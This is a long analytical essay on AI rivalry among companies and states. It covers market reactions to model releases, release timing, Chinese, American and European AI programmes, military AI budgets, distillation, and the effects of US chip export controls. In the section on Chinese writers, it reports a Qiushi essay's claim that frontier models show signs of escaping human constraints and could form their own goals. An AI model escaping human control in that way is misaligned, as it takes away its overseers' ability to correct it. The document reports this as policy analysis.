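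Larger samples suggest that a typical release helps some shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use rises to companies at the other end of the scale. Over the six trading days starting with a release by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI, the first group's shares outperformed the second's by an average of 1.7%. Adjusting for other common influences on share prices reduces the difference to 0.9%, which falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

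Investors also seem to distinguish between open and closed models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical closed release and rose by about as much around a typical open one. The study covers 47 releases and the 15 trading days before and after each, so many of these periods overlap. Björkegren adjusts for this, but the results still depend on release dates being unrelated to anything else that moves bond prices.

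### Do releases cluster?

If companies often rush out models in response to one another, their release dates should be closer together than they would be by chance. The table lists the main models that the three leading American companies released between January 2025 and July 2026, leaving out smaller and faster versions such as Google's Flash models.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
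| Jan–Mar 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb) | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar) |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | Claude 4 (22 May) | GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), o3 (16 Apr) | – |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep) | GPT-5 (7 Aug) | – |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) |
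| Apr–Jun 2026 | Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Sonnet 5 (30 Jun) | GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | – |
| Jul 2026 | Opus 5 (24 Jul) | GPT-5.6 (9 Jul) | – |

The 26 models form 208 pairs of models from different companies. By a rough calculation, if release dates were random, about 5.4 of those pairs (2.6%) would come out within a week of each other.

There are seven, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 30% of the time. It would take ten to meet the usual 5% standard. The dates therefore don't clearly show that these companies time their releases around one another. But with a sample of only 26 models, the calculation could easily miss moderate clustering.

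Companies can also release models at about the same time because the same dates suit them all. In February 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all released models around the Lunar New Year, when Chinese people spend more time online. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this pattern has become self-reinforcing, because each company now expects its competitors to choose the same weeks.

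The two closest releases in the table show that a change of date can mean little. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. According to ForkLog, they had planned to launch at the same time, but Anthropic moved its release 15 minutes earlier. Anthropic may well have been reacting to OpenAI, but the change did not speed up AI development.

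### Earlier launches and faster development

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days. If it brings one launch forward by ten days, customers get that model sooner but wait 100 days for the next, which arrives on the original schedule. If it instead hires enough researchers and buys enough chips to finish a model every 80 days, it will be 40 days ahead after four models and still gaining.

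Only the second response is the extra investment that a reaction function describes. A company can bring forward only models that are nearly finished, so it cannot keep launching earlier unless its research also speeds up. An earlier launch can still matter, because it may win customers whose payments fund later research, or leave less time for safety testing.

Most of the quick responses to these four releases seem to have been changes to launch dates, prices or priorities. The response most likely to reflect a lasting increase in effort is Google's reorganisation after ChatGPT, which took about eight months to produce Gemini. A study that follows rivals for only a few weeks will find many launches but miss longer-term changes like Google's.

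The time between a company's technical advances would be a better measure of its pace. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) finds that leading developers typically take 2.6 to 4.8 months to improve on their own best score on a given test. If a rival's surprise release leads a developer to invest more, that interval should shorten over the following year or two, and by more than at developers less threatened by the release.

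## How governments respond to each other's AI programmes

Governments react to each other more slowly than companies do. OpenAI postponed several projects within two weeks of Gemini 3's release, but a ministry needs months to write a national plan, and a legislature may take another year to fund it. Governments publish their reasons for acting, which companies rarely do. Officials choose those reasons partly to win budgets or reassure foreigners, so it is useful to check them against when governments acted and how much money they committed.

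### China's plans

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that began in China. About 280 million people in China watched. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for China to match the leading countries in AI by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That month, two professors who had advised the government told *The New York Times* that AlphaGo's win had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

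AlphaGo's March 2016 win over Lee Sedol probably raised AI's priority in China more than it changed the country's direction. The State Council had already included AI in its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, eight months before the match. China's 2017 AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition and noted that other major countries had made it a national strategy, but it also listed faster growth and help with an ageing population among the expected benefits.

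*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's approach back to a long tradition of using science to develop the country and build the state. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) adds a domestic political motive, the Communist Party's wish to stay in control. In Richardson's terms, both motives belong to grievance, because they would remain if no other country had an AI programme.

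China's current policy is mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for reaching AGI. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 extends AI Plus and emphasises China's data, its complete range of industries and its many places to apply AI, according to Yang Jianlei (2026) in the party journal *Red Flag Manuscript*.

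Yang does want China to lead, and describes moving from following to leading as a key problem, since Western researchers made most of the main theoretical breakthroughs. Yang also thinks that outside pressure often stimulates innovation, and that a shift from building ever-larger models to practical use would suit China.

China's largest state fund relevant to AI invests in chips. Its third phase, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($48 billion). A separate AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), some of which comes from the chip fund. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that Chinese AI investment that year would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan, with up to 400 billion ($56 billion) coming from government. At that upper figure, the state would pay for more than half of Chinese AI investment, whereas private companies pay for most of it in the United States.

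### American plans

China's 2017 plan evidently changed what American officials said about AI more than it changed the US civilian research budget. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report in March 2021 warned that China aimed to overtake the United States within a decade. The commission wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year and reach $32 billion by 2026. For 2024, the government requested only $2 billion to $3 billion, depending on what counts as AI research.

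President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It recommends more than 90 actions, including removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and selling American AI abroad, but it has no budget of its own. Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1 and four days before R1 shook the stock market, so the later alarm about R1 did not prompt the plan.

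In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to connect government supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can help design and run experiments. In the order, he again described a race for technological dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The first awards, in December, totalled about $320 million, roughly 1% of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

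Chinese commentators may think the American government is spending more on AI than its public budget shows. Zhou Li (2026), in an essay for a Beijing reading club, describes the $500 billion Stargate plan as a government attempt to secure America's advantage. Private investors are supposed to pay for Stargate, but a foreign official who counted it as state spending would estimate the American programme at more than a thousand times the size of the first Genesis awards.

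### Europe responds to an ally

In February 2025, three weeks after the Stargate announcement, the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. Private investors had pledged €150 billion, and the other €50 billion was to come from public funds. The plan includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. France announced about €110 billion in further pledges, mostly from private investors and much of it from abroad. President Macron called these pledges France's equivalent of Stargate.

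| Programme | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) | Public |
| China's AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Public |
| Genesis Mission, first awards | $0.32 billion | Public |
| InvestAI | €50 billion | Public, planned |
| InvestAI | €150 billion | Private, pledged |
| France's 2025 pledges | About €110 billion | Mostly private |

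Macron's comparison refers directly to another country's programme. But the Commission had begun adapting its public supercomputers for AI a year earlier, so American plans probably added to ambitions Europe already had.

Europe worries mainly about depending on companies from an allied country, the United States. It has responded partly by spending money, but Zhou writes that it is also adopting Chinese open-weight models to avoid relying on a single supplier. A country that fears dependence can turn to its supplier's rival instead of matching the supplier's spending. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, thinks almost every country outside the United States and China will have to do something similar, because none of them can control every stage from chips to finished models.

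### Military AI

The largest new request for public money came from the US Department of War, which asked for $102.5 billion for autonomous weapons and AI for the 2027 financial year. The table lists the reasons given in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

| Item | Request ($ billion) | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them | 53.6 | Lessons of recent conflicts |
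| Government-owned AI computing | 46.0 | Scattered chips are inefficient, and a shared system would bring lasting strategic advantage |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 | Classified |
| AI demonstration projects | 0.5 | Staying ahead of adversaries |

The part of the Pentagon's request that covers AI computing does not name China. But "strategic advantage" implies an advantage over somebody, so rivalry is probably part of the case for this money too. Even so, Alphabet alone spent more on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 than the Pentagon requested for AI computing.

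Most of the money the Pentagon requested for drones was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme.

Congress had not provided that money by the autumn. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), most of it depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that officials said in June they would consider cutting conventional weapons to protect drone spending if that bill failed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion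 in October. This request probably overlaps with the earlier $53.6 billion, which was itself a reconciliation request, although Oliverio (2026) treats the two as separate in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers far less through the ordinary budget than the Pentagon requested. It has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. If Congress approved only that amount, measuring the American response to China by the Pentagon's request would overstate it several times over.

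#### What is known about China

China's official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan ($246 billion), with no separate figure for AI. The best public estimate of military AI spending comes from *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University. They found 343 AI contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The contracts included work on drones, intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment would need repairs. Secret contracts would not have appeared in those records, and the estimate is a weak guide to spending six years later.

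The United States and China each cite the other when discussing their own military plans. When the Pentagon announced the Replicator drone programme in August 2023, Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority through new technology, and predicted that "intelligent" warfare was coming. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania found that Chinese military thinkers had closely studied American AI programmes.

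A government may cite a rival to justify a programme and still not sustain it. Defense One (2026) reports that by 2025 Replicator was struggling because it had no permanent home or steady budget, and the Pentagon dissolved it late that year. The very large funding request was for its successor and came after two more years of fighting in Ukraine.

#### The war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives armed forces a reason to buy autonomous weapons even if no rival has better AI. Pilots normally steer drones by radio, which an enemy can jam, but a drone that can recognise and follow its target can finish the attack without the pilot. An army that expects jamming would want such drones whatever it thought about the race to AGI. Späth counts more than 200 Ukrainian companies working on AI drones.

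Private investors have responded too. In a Chatham House paper, Bego (2026) calls Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine a major cause of renewed interest in military technology. Bego cites an estimate that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024.

War and rivalry are hard to separate in official explanations. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together, and criticises the armed forces for being slow to apply lessons from modern battlefields. The war in Ukraine also involves an arms race, as Ukraine and Russia copy and counter each other's drones. Competition with China and the Pentagon's own growing use of AI are likelier reasons than the war for a $46 billion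 computing system.

Public opinion shows a similar mixture of rivalry and other motives. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries. In Europe, those who distrusted Russia were more likely to support military AI. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their own side cannot do without, which is a form of arms-race reasoning. But the best predictor of support was the belief that AI is beneficial, which does not depend on having a rival.

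### Are the United States and China in one race?

Some American advisers think the United States and China both want a decisive lead in AI. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Späth also describes AI as "first-past-the-post" for these two countries, because frontier models, computing power and talent will help decide which of them dominates. Späth thinks other countries can get good enough AI without building a frontier model.

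That position is difficult to reconcile with another of Späth's findings, that open-weight models keep catching up with the frontier within months. Being first is worth little if a second country catches up that quickly. Both claims can be true only if something eventually stops followers from catching up, such as AI that rapidly improves itself or better protection of leading models.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh made the best-known case against describing AI development as a race. They argued that this language could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it makes cooperation harder and encourages people to cut corners on safety, and that it could also start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of China racing for a decisive lead through superintelligence,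 and that the Chinese government was more interested in using AI across the economy.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) map out how the belief could produce the race. In their diagram, once leaders judge their AI programme by a rival's relative power, they put more electricity, water and skilled workers into it. The rival does the same, and each also gains a reason to damage the other's supplies. The diagram is a hypothesis without data, so it cannot show how much of today's spending began this way.

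#### What Chinese writers say

The clearest recent Chinese statement about AI's dangers is an essay signed Qing Yuan, published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop its own goals during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Qing blames unnamed countries for treating too much of AI as a security matter and splitting the industry with export controls. Qing proposes that countries start cooperating in less sensitive areas, such as disaster relief, but does not call for slower development.

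The essay is good evidence that warnings about losing control are acceptable at a high level of the party. It is weaker evidence about China's aims, because an article on global governance is an unlikely place to announce a race, and its complaints about foreign restrictions also serve China's interests. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

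Other official writing also varies with its audience. In the *People's Daily*, Huan Yu Ping (2026) rejects "zero-sum games" in AI, and China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, contrasts the Genesis Mission with China's view of AI as a global public good. Both appeal to foreign governments that China wants as partners. Zhou, writing for Chinese readers, describes major countries fighting fiercely for the commanding heights of future development. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di proposes using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, which is competition for customers and influence.

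Chinese companies are more openly interested in AGI than their government is. DeepSeek has described AGI as its goal since it started, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but mostly not superintelligence, though Wu is an exception.

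Overall, the evidence favours ÓhÉigeartaigh on government policy. A state racing to AGI would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories, whereas China's published targets are for spreading AI through factories, offices and homes. China could still have secret programmes. It could also switch to racing for AGI without much visible preparation, because the same companies and data centres serve both purposes. Bego distinguishes between races to build the best models, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and thinks China is better placed in the last two, so the United States could build the best models and still lose the other races.

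### Who gains from talk of a race

AI companies have a financial interest in this dispute. The AI Now Institute argues that, since the mid-2010s, industry advocates have used competition with China mainly to resist regulation, including a federal privacy law, a package of competition bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. It argues that since about 2023 the same reasoning has also brought companies direct support, such as investment and help building infrastructure. OpenAI recently used this argument in its request to train on copyrighted material.

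The main reply is that China can be a real threat even if companies profit from saying so. In February 2024, American security agencies and their allies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport operators, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies thought the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. More capable AI could make such attacks cheaper.

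Government concern about China does not always produce the policies companies want. It led to chip export controls, which Nvidia opposed because it lost customers. Nvidia now encourages other governments to build "sovereign AI" in their own data centres, usually with Nvidia's chips.

Both sides can be right, because a threat can be real without justifying every policy that a company attaches to it. Better security at AI laboratories would make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. Blocking a privacy law might give American developers more data, but it would do nothing about hackers in a water company's network. Officials can therefore accept the warning and still ask how each request would reduce the danger.

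### How a leader's investment can help its rival

If the follower can learn from the leader, the leader's extra spending to stay ahead also speeds up the follower. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, such as programming problems, and collects its answers. The developer discards the answers that fail a test and trains its own model to produce the rest. The leader may have needed months of expensive trial and error to teach its model to solve such problems, while the follower pays only for the answers and a shorter round of training.

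In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A medium-sized Qwen model from Alibaba solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition after the researchers trained it by trial and error. It solved 73% when they instead trained it on R1's answers, using about 800,000 examples. The result shows that distillation works, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek copied another company, because R1 is DeepSeek's own model.

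The effect on a race is easy to calculate. Suppose the leader gains v points a year on some test of capability. The follower gains h points a year from its own research, and learning from the leader adds s points a year for each point of the gap between them. The gap settles at

(v − h)/s.

With invented values of v = 14, h = 8 and s = 0.75, the gap is 8 points and both developers advance at 14 points a year. If the leader speeds up to 20, the gap grows to 16 points, but the follower eventually advances at 20 a year too, without improving its own research. If the leader slows to 11, so does the follower, and the gap shrinks to 4. Restricting distillation enough to halve s doubles the original gap to 16 points without making either developer faster in the long run.

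The American and Chinese governments dispute how large s is in reality. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", *The Next Web* reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (November 2026). Developers everywhere use it, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

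Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. An American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, Moonshot of 3.4 million and MiniMax of 13 million. DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distil R1, so those exchanges alone are unlikely to explain its progress. MiniMax's total is large enough to have made a real difference.

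A follower also needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it. If distillation is the main cause of China's progress, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as American companies get better at blocking distillation. Researchers would have to separate that effect from any change in China's supply of chips.

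## What chip export controls did to the pace of both sides

The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022, in the clearest case of one state trying to slow another's AI development. The restrictions can slow China by leaving its developers with less computing power, but they can also speed it up by prompting its government and companies to put more money and effort into replacing what they can no longer buy.

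### What the controls cover

Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell certain products to China, and the department can refuse. The first rules covered chips above a set level of performance and the machines that make them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which catch chips that Nvidia had slowed down to meet the first rules |
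| December 2024 | New controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, which the government lifted in July |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the stronger H200 |
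| November 2026 | New controls on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The H200 licences led to few sales at first. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, and China began admitting the chips only in August, case by case. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of them in one quarter before it stopped shipping in November, Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

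The November rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closes a gap in the earlier ones, which let a Chinese company rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company.

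### Why computing power limits training

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training the model would take one chip 174,000 days. A developer with 10,000 chips would finish in 17 days, and one with 1,000 chips would need almost six months. The second developer can still build the model but can try far fewer ideas in a year.

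Developers also need the same chips to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about equally between research and serving users. A developer short of chips may have to choose between developing its next model and serving its paying customers.

### How much computing power China has

Researchers compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power on paper.

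| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| China's total stock | 2 to 2.7 million |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| OpenAI in 2025 | 1.7 million |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the higher estimate of China's stock, which also counts chips that Chinese companies use through Western cloud services. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and arrived at 2.8 million, though with a good deal of guesswork. By either count, OpenAI alone had more than half as much computing power as all of China.

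Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, its best chip does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Controls on chipmaking machines account for much of this difference. Without the most advanced machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC.

Part of the direct effect of chip export controls has come years after the rules. Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, and in 2025 the company relied heavily on foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

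SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them. Both estimates can be right, because a processor without enough fast memory is of limited use for AI.

#### Smuggling

The controls regulate sales but give officials no way to check where a chip ends up. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It got 530,000 H100-equivalents by adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing from legal supply chains, then allowing for undetected cases. It got 700,000 by multiplying the number of sellers in China by how much each seems to sell.

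The combined estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power, but the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes undetected. New cases keep appearing. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to *5G CATS* (2026).

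#### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that its capital spending for the year would be lower than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. A month later, DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

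DeepSeek's report is the most useful of these statements because it connects the shortage to a specific weakness. A shortage alone is poor evidence that the controls are working, since American companies such as Alphabet are also short of computing power.

The controls also made computing power from legal chips more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. At that rate, China paid about $82,000 for the computing power of one H100, a chip that cost about $25,000. This comparison understates the H20's value for serving users, because the chip has fast memory, but it was poor value for training.

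### How China replaced American chips

China launched the 344-billion-yuan third phase of its national chip fund 19 months after the first controls. Some of that money would probably have come without them, because China had already put about 139 billion yuan into the first phase in 2014 and 204 billion into the second in 2019. If the third phase had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have been about 300 billion. That comparison may understate the reaction to US restrictions, because the second phase came a few months after the United States restricted sales to Huawei and may itself have been partly a response.

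Chinese companies have bought many more domestic chips. Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, about 40% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that their share will reach 50% in 2026. It reports that buyers of older kinds of chip have switched to Chinese suppliers because they fear new controls, the government has pressed them to switch, and Chinese chips have improved. Only the fear of new controls is a direct reaction to American policy, although the existing controls probably also made the government press harder.

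The Chinese government has also restricted purchases. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China limited imports of the chip. When H200 licences followed, the chips got stuck at customs. Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia chips mainly in their overseas operations, while American regulators required Chinese buyers to use them only in China.

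China was giving up computing power it could have had immediately in order to guarantee customers for its own chip makers. Chinese policy therefore caused some of the shortage in 2025 and 2026, although the American controls gave China a strong reason to adopt that policy. The episode suggests that lifting a control does not undo the reaction to it, because a government that has learned its supply can be cut off has reason to keep paying for a substitute after the supply resumes.

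#### Buying machines from other countries

China also bought more chipmaking equipment from countries other than the United States. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) used monthly trade figures from 2017 to August 2024 to compare products under American controls with products and destinations that the controls did not affect. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Other countries' sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, with the largest increase coming from the European Union.

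The increase probably came both from Chinese companies building factories to replace foreign chips and from their stocking up before other governments imposed controls of their own, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023. The study cannot separate the two motives, and trade categories are too broad to show how advanced the machines were.

#### Training with fewer chips

Developers can also try to train good models with less computing power. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent ran its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. The model has 389 billion parameters but uses only 52 billion for any one token, so it needs about 13% of the arithmetic of a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

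Gupta and colleagues argue that such methods have eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution article for the stronger claim that the controls may be accelerating Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently.

Chinese engineers had more reason than American ones to save computing power. But Google researchers published the main idea behind Hunyuan-Large's design years before the controls, and American developers use it too. Because everyone can use the method, a developer with ten times as many chips can still train a much larger model. To show that the controls caused the savings, researchers would need evidence that efficiency improved faster in China than elsewhere after 2022.

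### Studies of Chinese companies under controls

The best evidence of an induced effect comes from an earlier US rule. In 2006 the US government proposed restricting 77 types of product with military uses, then dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

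The affected companies' research spending rose by 49% relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications by 41%. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted products, patent applications for related technology more than quadrupled. However, officials chose the 18 products after considering each one's military value and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways.

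*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for the Entity List, which names companies, such as Huawei, that need a licence to buy American technology. The study matched listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones in the same industries. After listing, a company's patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors.

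This may explain why the two studies disagree. A company that loses an imported part still has its research staff and foreign partners, who can work on a replacement. A company on the Entity List can lose those partners too, and may have less money for research. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing reduced a company's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, compared with unlisted companies.

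Those losses could overstate the harm to China as a whole, because customers may have moved to unlisted Chinese competitors. A listed company can also move business into a new firm, and that shift would not appear in the data. Albertson and colleagues cite several other studies in which listed companies increased their research and patents, so researchers have not settled whether the effect was positive or negative.

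None of these studies tests how the 2022 chip controls affected AI developers. Patents would be a poor measure of that effect, because DeepSeek and its competitors publish many of their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them. The 2007 study is most relevant to companies that make chips, memory and chipmaking machines, because these companies are replacing physical products that China used to import.

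### The cost to American companies

Critics argue that the controls also slow the United States, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. The think tank ITIF modeled a complete break with China, a much more drastic policy than the one in force, and estimates that it would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales in the first year and reduce their research spending by 24%.

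Early evidence does not show that the controls reduced innovation by American companies. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared American companies affected by the October 2022 rules with similar unaffected companies and found that the affected ones increased their research spending and patent filings by more. The likely reason is that demand for AI chips was growing quickly outside China, so the result does not mean that losing Chinese customers helped.

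Nvidia's recent sales to China, $2.4 billion of H200s, were also small, at less than 3% of its revenue for the three months to April 2026. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell American companies the chips it would have sold to Chinese ones, which speeds up American development a little. A company selling machines for making older kinds of chip might find it harder to replace its Chinese customers.

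The United States has also slowed one of its own AI developers through export controls. In 2026 the government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). This is why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 that June.

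### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the main safety argument for the controls in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that a lead of one or two years could give researchers time to learn how to look inside AI models before the models become extremely powerful. Anthropic also gains commercially when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

Suppose China is seven months behind, and controls halve its speed. It then needs 14 months to reach the current American level. American developers could spend ten of those months on safety and still be ahead. Without the controls, they would lose the lead if they paused for eight months. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader becomes more careful as its lead grows.

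But that model has one leader, while the United States has three companies close together. A longer lead over China does not give Anthropic a longer lead over OpenAI. If Anthropic alone spent ten months on safety, it would fall behind its American competitors. The companies can use that time for safety only if a law or an agreement slows all three, and otherwise they may use it to race one another.

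The opposing argument is that the controls make an agreement with China harder to reach. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a trailing state may refuse a joint pause because pausing would almost guarantee its defeat. A larger American lead would give China more reason to refuse. The controls have also become a Chinese grievance, which Qing Yuan raises in an essay in *Qiushi*.

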